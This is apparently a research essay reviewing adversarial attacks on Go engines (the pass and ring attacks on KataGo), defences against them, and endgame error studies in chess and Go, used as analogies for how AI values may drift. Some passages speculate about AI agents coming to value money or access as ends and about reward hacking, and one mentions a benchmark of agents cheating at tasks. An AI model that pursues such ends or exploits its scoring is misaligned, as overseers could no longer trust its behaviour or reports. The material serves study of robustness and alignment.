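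*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) tested AlphaZero on 53 chess positions that many humans find manageable but that mislead computers. With a million search visits per position, it solved 3.64% of them. Another version, which began some of its practice games from those positions but wasn't given the answers, solved 96.23%. When trained on only some of the positions, it solved 88.24% of the others. The engine had always been able to learn these positions, but ordinary self-play had never led it to them. The results show that search during play can be a poor substitute for correction in training. They don't show how often neglected errors come up in normal games, because people composed the puzzles to confuse computers. The added training also depended on an outside standard, since the rules of chess determined the result of each practice game.

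Neglect in training can reinforce itself. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) points out that errors in the policy and the value estimate affect the search results from which the next network learns, and hence the games it will play. A network also has limited capacity, so a rare case may not be worth learning properly. One explanation of the ring attack, in the online discussion *Go has been un-solved*, is that KataGo counts the empty points next to a ring of stones several times over as it works its way round. KataGo would need a more complicated method to count correctly, and large rings are so rare in its games that such a method presumably isn't worth learning.

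The most famous mistake by a Go engine came from neglecting a move during play. In the only game AlphaGo lost to Lee Sedol, it failed to anticipate his 78th move. According to *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), its search had set aside lines that seemed irrelevant to winning, and the move was too unlike earlier positions for AlphaGo to judge its importance. Experts considered AlphaGo's next several moves poor. Lee was trying to win the game and had not been trained against AlphaGo to find that weakness.

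An engine neglects more moves when its policy concentrates probability on only a few. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) explains that a network trained on search visits keeps several reasonable moves in play, because the visits were spread over several moves. If a policy instead learned a single correct answer for each position, any search it guided would explore only one move. Short searches also lead to neglect because they mostly repeat the network's initial preference, as *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) notes, and so add little new information to training.

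Search can neglect the best option even when every value is exact and the priors are equal. In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) imagine a chain of steps at which an agent can stop or go on. Stopping immediately earns nearly the full reward, each later stop earns a little less, and reaching the end earns the full reward. Everything just past the first stop looks worse, so the search keeps returning to the early stops. For a chain of 20 steps and a typical value of *c*, AlphaZero's rule needs more than 10^70 visits to reach the end, while trying every path would take about a million. Such worst cases are a poor guide to ordinary play, and *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) observes that they do not explain why a closely related rule succeeds in Go with so few visits. But they do show that a search guided by averages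 is not guaranteed to find the best plan in any reasonable time.

### What exploration noise and forced visits can fix

To avoid neglecting moves, KataGo adds random noise to its priors and uses the forced visits that Wu added. For the noise, it multiplies each prior by 0.75 and distributes the remaining quarter at random, mostly to a few moves. If the best move in the earlier example, with its prior of 0.001, receives a fifth of that quarter, its prior rises to about 0.05. While the noise is on, KataGo also stops marking down unexamined moves, so the search reaches the best move within a few dozen visits instead of after 42,000.

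Forced visits then guarantee any move that search has tried a minimum number of visits, equal to

$$n_{\text{forced}}=\sqrt{2\,P(a)\,N}$$

With a prior of 0.05 and 1,000 total visits, that comes to 10 forced visits. Most moves tried because of noise are bad, and Wu did not want the policy to learn them. So before training, KataGo removes forced visits from the record, except where search would have chosen the move anyway based on its results.

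These measures work well against a wrong prior. Noise gives the move a chance, the forced visits return good values, and search then keeps visiting the move without help. They do little against a wrong value estimate that a whole region shares, because all ten visits return the same low number, KataGo removes them from the record, and the policy learns nothing from them. Leela's training settings have the same limitation. They give every unexamined move the default score of a guaranteed win, so search evaluates each one at least once. But if that first evaluation is bad, the second visit comes no sooner than it would have without the measure.

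Random noise isn't necessarily the best way to choose which moves to explore. According to *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel*, it doesn't guarantee that search will improve on the policy when there are few visits, and the paper proposes drawing a varied set of moves to examine instead. KataGo also applies its noise only to the first move of each search, in positions that its games reach. If the engine never builds and attacks a large ring when playing itself, exploring other positions more won't teach it about large rings. Starting games from neglected positions is the more direct remedy, but someone has to know which positions those are.

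Developers could treat an AI's values in a similar way, by occasionally making it deliberate about decisions it normally makes by habit. This might expose many outdated estimates, but not a means that the AI had come to value as an end.

### Whether misaligned values appear first where search looks least

We can expect this because a network stores many judgments in the same weights, so training that improves one judgment slightly disturbs others. Search and feedback correct the judgments they examine, but the disturbances to the rest add up.

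A simple model shows how large the difference could be. Suppose every training step changes a judgment by a random amount with standard deviation *s*, and a fraction *f* of the steps begin with a check that restores it to the correct value. In the long run, the variance of the error, *V*, has to satisfy

$$V=(1-f)\,V+s^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sqrt{V}=\frac{s}{\sqrt f}$$

Under random disturbances, a judgment that training checks only once in 10,000 steps has a typical error 100 times as large as one it checks at every step. If misaligned values arise this way, they should be most severe where checks are rarest.

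The model treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but search corrects overestimates more reliably. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) analyses the hot stove effect, in which a learner who overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the error, while a learner who underrates an option mostly avoids it and stays mistaken. Denrell proves that this happens even if the learner still tries the disappointing option, but less often. In one example, an option's value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the results were good, but only once more if they were bad. The learner's final average is −0.14 in expectation, and about 59% of such learners end up with an average below 0. Most ideal reasoners, who allow for how much evidence they have, also finish with too low an estimate.

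This changes the prediction about values, because neglect should mostly lead an agent to undervalue things it rarely tries. An agent that loves money for its own sake overvalues it instead, and will keep coming back to it.

In self-play, the same network plays both sides. When KataGo overrated the player with the ring, it also underrated the player who could attack the ring, so neither copy was likely to try the attack. The error therefore probably survived for much the reason Denrell describes, even though it looks like an exception because KataGo overrated its own position. An agent outside a game doesn't face a copy of itself that would leave its overestimates untested in this way, but other people and systems might share its mistakes.

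One objection is that if an agent rarely enters a region, the errors there rarely affect what it does. The model bears this out. If the agent meets a situation exactly as often as training checks it, the total effect on its behaviour is proportional to the frequency of the situation multiplied by the size of the error:

$$f\times\frac{s}{\sqrt f}=s\sqrt f$$

A situation that is 10,000 times rarer has errors 100 times as large but contributes only a hundredth as much error overall. The largest errors would be in rare situations, which hardly anyone examines, but unless the damage rises steeply with the size of the error, an observer would see misaligned behaviour first in common ones.

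This objection is weak when the agent acts on a judgment much more often than anything checks it. For example, an assistant might make the routine decision of how much to tell its user thousands of times a day, without ever deliberating about it or getting feedback that reveals a poor choice, so its errors could be both large and frequent. The objection also depends on rare situations staying rare, which they may not once an agent gains new powers or people put it to a new use. The prediction holds in both cases, but it applies to judgments that go uncorrected, whether or not the situations are unusual.

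A more damaging objection is that training may reward the error, whereas the model assumes that checks reveal the truth. Search then has no tendency to neglect the error, because the PUCT rule sends most visits to the option with the highest estimated value, even if that option is overrated. If feedback confirms the high estimate, training reinforces it, and the error can grow even though search examines it often. This happens in reward hacking, when a system learns to exploit mistakes in how people or programs score it.

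Money and access seem to be the means most likely to become ends. They fit this description better than neglect, because training usually rewards pursuing them. The prediction therefore applies best to mistaken estimates and to ends that the agent has come to undervalue because it seldom considers them, and it applies poorly to means that have become ends and that training rewards.

Giving an agent more time to deliberate would help show whether it neglects its values when acting or its final standard has changed. Its behaviour should improve in the first case, while in the second it should pursue the wrong end more skilfully. But a lack of improvement would not prove that the standard had changed. KataGo's only standard was winning at Go, and it still failed to improve on some positions after a billion search visits.

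## Opponents trained to beat Go engines

### How the attacker learns

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker by having it play against KataGo instead of copies of itself. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but it had no access to the network's weights.

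The attacker uses those outputs in its search. On its own turns, it chooses which moves to examine much as KataGo does, using the PUCT rule. On KataGo's turns, it draws a move from KataGo's policy, whereas a normal engine would look for the best reply. It can therefore find plans that work against KataGo's likely replies, even plans that a novice would see through.

This method treats KataGo as if it moved without searching. The researchers also built a more exact version that runs KataGo's own search whenever the attacker considers one of KataGo's turns. If the attacker makes 600 visits per move and KataGo makes a million, this version could need hundreds of millions of visits for a single move, so they used it only in limited tests.

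The attacker started with random weights, so it would have lost every game to a strong engine and had little to learn from. The researchers therefore raised KataGo's strength in stages. They began with early checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, and moved to a later one whenever the attacker won more than half its games. The last checkpoint, from June 2022, was the strongest network available at the time. To train their main attacker, they then let that network search, and increased the search from 2 visits per move to 131,072, mostly by doubling it. The attacker had to win 75% of its games before each increase.

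### The pass attack

A Go player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. Under the rules that computer programs use, each side scores a point for every stone on the board and for every empty point that only its own stones enclose. An empty area that borders both colours scores for neither side. Before scoring, human players usually agree which stones are doomed and remove them. The computer rules have no such step, so a player who wants the points has to capture those stones before the game ends.

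The researchers trained their first attacker only against KataGo without search. The attacker secures one corner and leaves a few weak stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo dominates. KataGo could easily capture those stones, but it passes while they are still there. The attacker then passes too, and KataGo scores almost nothing for its huge area. KataGo made this mistake in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, it estimated on average that it would win by about 134 points, but it lost by 86 once the attacker passed.

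The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo, and training the attacker took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues had turned off KataGo's settings for human-style play and used scoring rules that KataGo had trained on, which is evidence against the explanation some people suspected, that KataGo was just following human custom.

A little search stops the attack. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost 15% of its games. The more exact version of the attacker, which took KataGo's search into account, won 88% at 8 visits but 8% at 16, and the attack no longer worked at 32. KataGo needs roughly 128 visits to play better than the best humans, so search fixes this flaw long before the engine becomes superhuman. Search helps because if KataGo considers passing and the attacker's most damaging reply is also to pass, the game is over and the search uses the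 real score.

Without search, KataGo can lose to crude scripts. One script places stones at random around the outermost part of the board that still has room. Playing White, it won 45% of its games against the June 2022 network, which plays at about the level of a weak professional without search. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second, and most of the scripts' wins depended on that bonus. An earlier KataGo network lost every game to this script and to another that chose legal moves at random. But the scripts did poorly against either network once the network had 4 visits of search.

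### The ring attack

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass until its only remaining moves were inside its own safe territory. The pass attacker lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched engine. The patch also created a new weakness. In some standoffs, whoever moves first loses their stones, so the right move is to pass. Another attacker learned to set up these standoffs, and it beat the patched engine but lost to the original.

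The main attacker trained against the patched engine and found a different weakness, which the original engine also has. Its method is usually called the cyclic attack because it relies on a group of stones that forms a closed loop.

A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker first builds a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker surrounds the ring from the outside, trapping it between the attacker's inner and outer stones. KataGo rates the ring as safe and keeps playing elsewhere until it can no longer save it.

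In one game the researchers analysed closely, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The attacker started the inner group at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found.

Search helps much less against the ring attack than against the pass attack. The ring attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move, which is enough to play far better than any human. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, a setting at which KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. With so few games, the 72% figure could be off by about 12 percentage points either way.

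Those win rates understate how often KataGo misjudged the ring. In 5 of the 9 games that the attacker lost at a million visits, it had reached a winning position but let KataGo escape because it simulated KataGo's replies without search. The exact version of the attacker found the winning move in all five positions when it simulated enough of KataGo's search.

### What training against search selects for

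The two attacks probably differ so much because the attackers trained against different opponents. Suppose a network has 100 exploitable flaws, and search repairs 95 of them. An attacker that trains against the network without search can win with any of the 100, so it will probably settle on one that search would repair. If the network uses search while the attacker trains, only the other five flaws will keep producing wins, so the attacker will end up with one of those if it finds any.

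The way the ring attack developed fits this explanation. After about 220 million training steps, the attacker was using a different trick to beat KataGo when KataGo played without search. It let KataGo build a large group with very few empty points beside it, surrounded the group with stones that KataGo could have captured, and then took the whole group. This trick won almost no games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. The attacker had mostly switched to rings by about 270 million steps, but it still struggled against search until nearly 500 million, when its traps began to take more moves to close.

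An attacker trained against an engine that searches does not always keep winning when the engine searches much more. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a later study of defences, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained several attackers against engines that made up to about 512 visits. Three still won many of their games when the engines made tens of thousands of visits, while three others became much weaker within a few thousand. The researchers suspect that the amount of training and the attacker's starting point also matter, but they could not predict which attacks would keep working.

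KataGo's failure at ten million visits is therefore unrepresentative of its errors. It shows that some errors survive a great deal of search, but the attacker's training had discarded the errors that search corrects. Nothing selects drift's errors for surviving deliberation, so deliberation might correct a larger share of them. However, an agent that acts on whichever plan looks best after deliberation makes a similar selection itself, because it favors plans whose errors deliberation missed.

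### How far ahead the trap lies

The attacker's win rate could fall when KataGo searches more simply because KataGo builds fewer rings, even if it judges them no better. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who rarely eats poisonous mushrooms because they hate all mushrooms, but is no better at telling which ones are poisonous. To rule this out, they tested KataGo on positions, taken from lost games, in which the danger already existed.

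The first test used an earlier version of the ring attacker, which had trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits per move. Pelrine, one of the researchers, took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo chose a winning move in 2 of the 10 positions with 5,000 visits, 5 with 50,000, 7 with 250,000 and 8 with 500,000. In one position, it chose a winning move at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000 and a winning one again at 250,000.

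Positions from the fully trained attacker's games were much harder for KataGo. The researchers took five positions from games in which the attacker had beaten KataGo at a million visits, and had KataGo search each one with a billion. It chose a losing move in all five. This shows that a thousand times more search can fail to correct a mistake. It does not show how often a billion visits would fail in general, because the sample is small and includes only games that KataGo had lost.

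KataGo also has to look further ahead to see the later traps. For 25 wins by each version of the attacker, the researchers counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture of the ring. The average was 6.36 for the earlier version and 8.36 for the full version, whose wins came against KataGo at ten million visits. If a search considered five plausible moves at every turn, looking eight moves ahead instead of six would mean following 25 times as many lines. KataGo searches more selectively, so the real factor could be quite different.

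Six of the 25 traps in the earlier set closed in three moves, whereas none in the later set closed in fewer than five. With 500,000 visits, KataGo solved five of those six. It still missed the sixth at a million visits but solved it at 2.5 million.

An attacker gains when the engine takes longer to detect its mistake, so the attacker's training lengthens that delay. Bad judgments about money or influence might also take a long time to become apparent, but that delay would depend on how the world works, and nobody would be extending it beyond what the agent's deliberation could foresee.

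### The same flaw in other engines

The ring attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman engines. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat those engines, and the attacker was predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's.

People have had more success with the same idea. After studying the attacker's games, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server, without computer help. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a very large handicap, and he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they made 100,000 visits per move. Other players used rings to defeat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. A person who understood the idea could adjust it to a new opponent, so the attacker's low win rates against other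 engines seem to reflect how closely it had adapted to KataGo.

Different teams built these engines, so a flaw they all share probably comes from their common design. To find out what triggers the misjudgment, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two. The difference completed or broke a ring but didn't change the best move or the safety of any group of stones. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently. The difference in evaluation was concentrated in a few parts of the network's 26th layer, and later training on ring positions changed those parts. This suggests that the network responds to the shape of the ring itself, although the misjudgment may begin in an earlier layer.

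One possible cause of the engines' vulnerability was the convolutional network that most of them use. *Beyond the Board* explains that these networks process the board in local patches, so they may struggle with a pattern larger than a patch. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training an engine with a vision transformer, which can relate all parts of the board at once. The engine reached about the level of a top professional at 65,536 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

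The new engine had the same weakness. The original ring attacker, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. After further training, an attacker won 78% even at 65,536 visits. The researchers also built a position on a small 11-by-11 board in which Black was winning but one of White's groups formed a ring. With 512 visits, the engine estimated White's chance of winning at about 80%. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate dropped to 2%.

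That makes convolution an unlikely cause, and the researchers now suspect self-play, in which an engine plays only opponents that share its misjudgments. Their experiment does not isolate self-play, because the transformer engine also kept KataGo's input features and output layers. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

The spread of the flaw across engines is better evidence about drift than the attacker's win rates. Several engines learned the same misjudgment in ordinary training, before anyone knew how to exploit it. If AI systems learn their judgments about money or influence by similar methods, they could acquire similar errors, and checking one system with another might not reveal them. But even a widespread flaw may rarely matter in ordinary use.

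### Defences that stop one attack but not the next

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions, at first 0.08%. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against the new network when the network used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the network searching with 4,096 visits. The attacker still used rings but built them slightly differently.

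Tseng and colleagues went on to attack later networks. They beat the December 2023 network with a new ring attack and with an unrelated method, the gift attack. In February 2024 the developer added positions from both to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits had dropped from 91% to zero. However, another attacker learned to use a larger, longer ring and won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits.

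The researchers also tried a more systematic defence, training KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's practice games were against the latest attacker and the rest were self-play. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against each attacker it practised on. But the attacker they trained against the final version won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits.

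The table gives the main results for each defence, with the attacker's total training compute as a share of the engine's.

| Engine | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Share of engine's compute |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Same | Original ring | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
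| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Same | New ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same | New ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring and gift positions | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, January 2024 | Final ring | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Same | Final ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
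| Same | Ring with many capturable stones | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer engine, January 2024 | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wang and colleagues had estimated that training the original attacker took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, but Tseng and colleagues gave a higher estimate for KataGo. The transformer's figure is so large because its attacker was trained starting from the original attacker, which had taken about four times as much compute as the transformer engine. The additional training alone took less compute than training the engine.

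The defences did make attacks harder. The larger ring won 56% of its games at 65,536 visits, whereas the original attacker had won 72% at ten million. Defending against a known attack also took relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. The researchers think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go engine robust, if they could find new attacks with less compute.

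KataGo did not learn the general lesson that a ring of stones can be captured. To a person, the various ring attacks are much the same, and the defence is simple, since capturing the small group inside the ring removes the danger. But practice against one kind of ring did not reliably help KataGo against others. Correcting an AI's judgments about particular cases might likewise leave the same mistake elsewhere, although ordinary users, unlike attackers, would not be searching for the cases the correction missed.

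The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, and the researchers did not test the larger, stronger networks that KataGo began to release that month. Networks of the design they attacked were still in use in 2026, when *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat at their tasks, had agents play Go against KataGo version 1.18.2 with one of them. *CheatBench* measures how the agents try to win and does not include a trained ring attack, so it does not show whether later training has removed the weakness. There is some reason to doubt that it has, because each earlier defence worked against old attacks but failed against new ones.

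### Where KataGo looks during an attack

Tseng and colleagues also measured how much search an engine needs to overcome each attack. They compared this with the amount it needs to beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. The defended engines needed more search than that against the strongest ring attacks. Search was much more effective against the gift attack.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones. It would then need to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids this. A group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead therefore survives, which badly damages KataGo's position. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without that rule.

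Tseng and colleagues suggest that the two attacks need KataGo to search in different places. A ring attack works better the less KataGo searches near the ring, and the attacker can arrange the fatal sequence so that the loss comes many moves later. The gift attack requires KataGo to search near the trap enough to rate the gift highly, but not enough to find what follows. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo will probably play one of those, and otherwise it will probably keep searching around the gift and find the danger, which is always only a few moves away.

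Pelrine's attempts to copy the attacks by hand are consistent with this. He managed the gift attack when KataGo made a single visit, but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. With the larger ring, he beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt, and he beat the transformer engine at 65,536. He needed more than 20 attempts to make the narrower ring attack work against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. When he succeeded, his last threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose, which may have drawn KataGo's search away from the danger.

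The ring attack therefore gives some support to the idea that errors last longest where an engine searches least. The support is indirect, because the researchers inferred where KataGo was searching from the course of the games and did not report how it had divided its visits. The original error is also partly responsible for the neglect, since KataGo searches little around the ring because it has already evaluated the ring as safe. An agent could fail to re-examine a bad judgment about its values for the same reason, even if no one were trying to distract it.

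## Errors measured without an opponent hunting for them

### Positions with a known answer

If both sides played perfectly from the same starting position, every game would have the same result. Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that when an engine plays against itself, each colour wins some of the games, so the engine must be making mistakes. But the results do not show which moves were wrong, and in the middle of a full game neither people nor computers know the right move.

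Programs have solved every chess position with seven or fewer pieces by working backward from the checkmates. The resulting database, called a *tablebase*, gives the outcome of every legal move if both sides play perfectly from then on. Researchers can therefore have an engine choose a move in each of many positions and count its mistakes. Because they do not select positions for being ones the engine plays badly, they can estimate two things that an attack cannot show: how common errors are across a whole class of positions, and what share of those errors search corrects.

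### Leela in chess endgames

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela Chess Zero on nine types of ending with three or four pieces, such as king and queen against king and rook. They left out lost positions and positions in which every move leads to the same result, which reduced the set to 20.7 million positions. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so taking longer to win did not count as a mistake.

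Without search, the strongest network chose a wrong move in 47,586 positions, or 0.23% of them. With 400 visits per move, it made 714 mistakes, about 98.5% fewer. In a thesis on the same experiments, Haque (2021) reports results for longer searches that total 249 mistakes at 800 visits and 89 at 1,600, the latter being about one mistake in 230,000 positions.

The network's learned judgments mattered even more than the search. An early, slightly smaller network, only 60 updates past random play, chose wrong moves in about two million positions without search. With 1,600 visits of search it still made 79,991 mistakes, more than the strong network made without search.

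The pattern also held in a harder ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen, where Haque tested a random 1% of positions. The policy was wrong in 1.86% of them, and 1,600 visits reduced that to 0.028%. This is again a 98.5% reduction, although the remaining error rate is more than 60 times the rate for the smaller endings. Search also helps Stockfish, a leading chess engine with a much simpler network and a different search method. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller compared the two engines with and without search in four endings, and found that 400 steps of search greatly reduced the mistakes of both.

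Haque and colleagues also examined individual positions to see when search helps. In one position, one queen move wins and another only draws. The policy gave the drawing move a slightly higher probability, 10.7% against 9.7%. However, the value estimate was 0.35 after the winning move and 0.01 after the drawing move, and the search switched to the winning move after a few visits. Most of the repairs happened this way, with a sound value estimate correcting the policy's error.

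When the value estimate is wrong, search can lead to a worse move. In another position, each side has a king and one pawn, and White wins only by advancing the pawn. The policy gave that move 35.6% and a king move that draws 34.8%. But the network valued the position after the pawn move at 0.11 and the position after the king move at 0.15, so Leela chose the king move at 400, 800 and 1,600 visits.

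The win is many moves away. Both pawns reach the far end of the board and become queens, and on the eighth move White's queen gives check along the bottom row. When Black's king steps aside, White captures the queen behind it. The network rates the early positions in this line as close to a draw, but its estimate rises above 0.99 once White gives check. The search began to reach those later positions at about 2,200 visits and settled on the pawn move from 2,700 onward. In a third position, Leela needed about 12,000 visits to find a winning move.

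These endings favour search because it can reach positions where the value estimates are reliable. In king and queen against king and rook, a search of 400 visits corrected every mistake when the forced checkmate was near. The remaining mistakes all involved checkmates many moves away.

### Whether rare positions have more errors

If search and training neglect rare situations, errors should be more common there. Haque and colleagues grouped positions by how many moves they were from a forced checkmate. They found that the policy made more mistakes in groups with fewer positions, even when the checkmate was close, but found no such relationship after search. This fits the idea that a network learns rare cases badly but search can still correct its mistakes when the engine chooses a move.

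However, a group with few positions in the tablebase is not necessarily rare in training, and Haque and colleagues left it to later work to count how often Leela had met each group. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, did count training positions, in smaller engines that they had trained on simpler games. In Connect Four, where players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, the frequency of the *n*th most common position was roughly

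$$S(n)\propto\frac{1}{n^{\alpha}},\qquad \alpha\approx 0.8\text{ to }1.0$$

With α = 1, the hundredth most common position comes up a hundredth as often as the most common one. Neumann and Gros compared the network's value estimates with the answers of an exact solver, and the error tended to grow as positions became rarer. But the rarer positions were much easier to solve by search, because most of them come late in the game, when few possibilities remain. In Connect Four, then, search can easily correct most of the network's worst estimates, but this isn't guaranteed elsewhere.

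The earlier estimate from the model of random disturbances, that a situation 10,000 times rarer contributes only a hundredth as much error overall, compares one rare situation with one common one. Under this frequency pattern, if α is 1, there are about 10,000 times as many situations at the lower frequency, so together they contribute 100 times as much error. Most of the observed error would then come from unfamiliar situations, even though each one is rare. This supports the prediction that errors appear first where training checks least. The calculation probably overstates the effect, since a network carries over some of what it learns in common situations to similar rare ones.

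An engine's own games would be the best place to measure how often it errs in ordinary use. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* compares an engine's Connect Four moves with an exact solver's, both in the engine's games against itself and in positions reached by random moves. The moves matched in 78.5% of cases in the engine's own games, but in only 58.9% of the random positions. There were only 56 random positions, and the solver ranks a quick win above a slow one, so some of the mismatches may not have changed the result. Still, the comparison suggests that testing an engine on every possible position can make it look less reliable than it is in the positions it normally reaches.

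The same experiments show how ordinary feedback can mislead. In the engine's own Connect Four games, the player to move was in a losing position 814 times, according to the solver. That player still won 117 times, about one in seven, because the opponent failed to take advantage. A value estimate trained on such wins will learn to rate those positions as good. The rules determine who won, but the result depends on the players' mistakes as well as the position's value.

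### KataGo against an exact solver

Go has no tablebases like those of chess, because the board fills up as the game goes on. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) therefore used endgames that a program can solve exactly. They started from 22 puzzles that the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe published in 1994. In each, White moves first and can win by half a point.

Most of the board in these puzzles already belongs safely to one side, and only small, separate fights remain. The solver works out every sequence of moves within each fight, calculates how much a move there would gain, and compares the gains to find the best move on the whole board. This takes far less work than an ordinary search, which would have to consider all the orders in which the players might switch between fights. Husna and Müller also used the solver to play some of the puzzles out perfectly,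 which gave them 126 easier positions.

Without search, KataGo's strong network chose a correct move in 94.3% of the 126 positions, and a search of 100 visits raised this to 98.3%. On the original puzzles, the same amount of search raised its success from 58.2% to 73.6%. Search removed about 69% of the mistakes in the easier set and 37% in the harder one, much less than in the chess endings. The comparison with chess is rough, because KataGo had a quarter as many visits as Leela.

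But more visits did not close the gap. Husna and Müller doubled the search ten times, up to 102,400 visits, and the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. Part of the decline may be chance. *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) reports that results varied considerably between runs, though five were averaged at each setting, and with only 22 puzzles, a single one changes the success rate by 4.5 percentage points. More clearly, a thousand times more search brought no steady improvement. A weaker network did improve steadily, but with 102,400 visits it solved only about 60% of the puzzles, roughly what the strong network solved without search.

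One position shows how a longer search can lead KataGo to a worse move. The position contains 29 separate fights, and Husna and Müller name four winning moves. The policy gave these moves about the same probability as several losing ones, and at first the search visited the winning moves less. After about 1,600 visits, the search's estimate for one winning move rose, and KataGo began to choose it. With still more search, that estimate fell, and KataGo switched to a losing move in the lower left, which received a growing share of the visits.

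KataGo's estimates for the losing moves stayed high throughout, so the search could not reliably distinguish them from the winning ones. To do so, it would probably have had to follow the remaining fights far enough to determine which side gained the last half point.

KataGo never solved another of the puzzles, even with more than 200,000 visits. Only one move wins, and the policy gave it a prior of about 10%, high enough for the search to examine it early. But KataGo estimated White's chance of winning at below 40% for every move it considered, although White wins with perfect play. After about 25,600 visits, almost all further visits went to a losing move that had started with a low prior. The search neglected the winning move because it had already examined and underrated it.

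Husna and Müller think the network has not learned the relative value of moves in long corridors of empty points, and often chooses a simple capture that gains slightly less. In the set of 126 positions with a single largest gain among the fights, KataGo with 100 visits found a winning move 97.6% of the time, but a move with the largest gain only 85% of the time. The researchers suggest that KataGo looks for any win and does not learn small differences between moves. A slightly inferior move usually doesn't change who wins, so training does little to correct it, but the same habit loses the game when the margin is half a point.

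Small error rates also add up. Husna and Müller had KataGo play against the solver from positions in the easier set, and it kept its win in 90.8% of the games, although it had chosen correctly in 98.3% of single decisions. If each decision carries an independent risk ε of a losing mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in *k* decisions is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

If each decision carries a 1.7% risk of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in six decisions is about 10%. The solver's perfect play was enough to punish whatever mistakes KataGo made, even without any information about KataGo's weaknesses.

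### Contradictions in ordinary chess positions

Most positions have no known correct evaluation, but if an engine gives widely different evaluations to two positions that should have the same value, at least one must be wrong. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) compared Leela's evaluations of such positions.

They used four checks. One swaps the two sides' pieces and mirrors the board. Another rotates or reflects a position without pawns, which makes no difference to the game. A third compares the evaluations before and after a player's only legal move. The last does the same with the move Leela recommends. Leela had 400 visits per evaluation, and its evaluations range from −1 to 1. The table gives the share of positions in which the two evaluations differed by more than each amount.

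| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Small contradictions were common in two of the checks, and large ones were rare in all four. The positions for the rotated boards were random arrangements of pieces, but the rest came from games between human masters. In one position from those games, which no one had built to fool Leela, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

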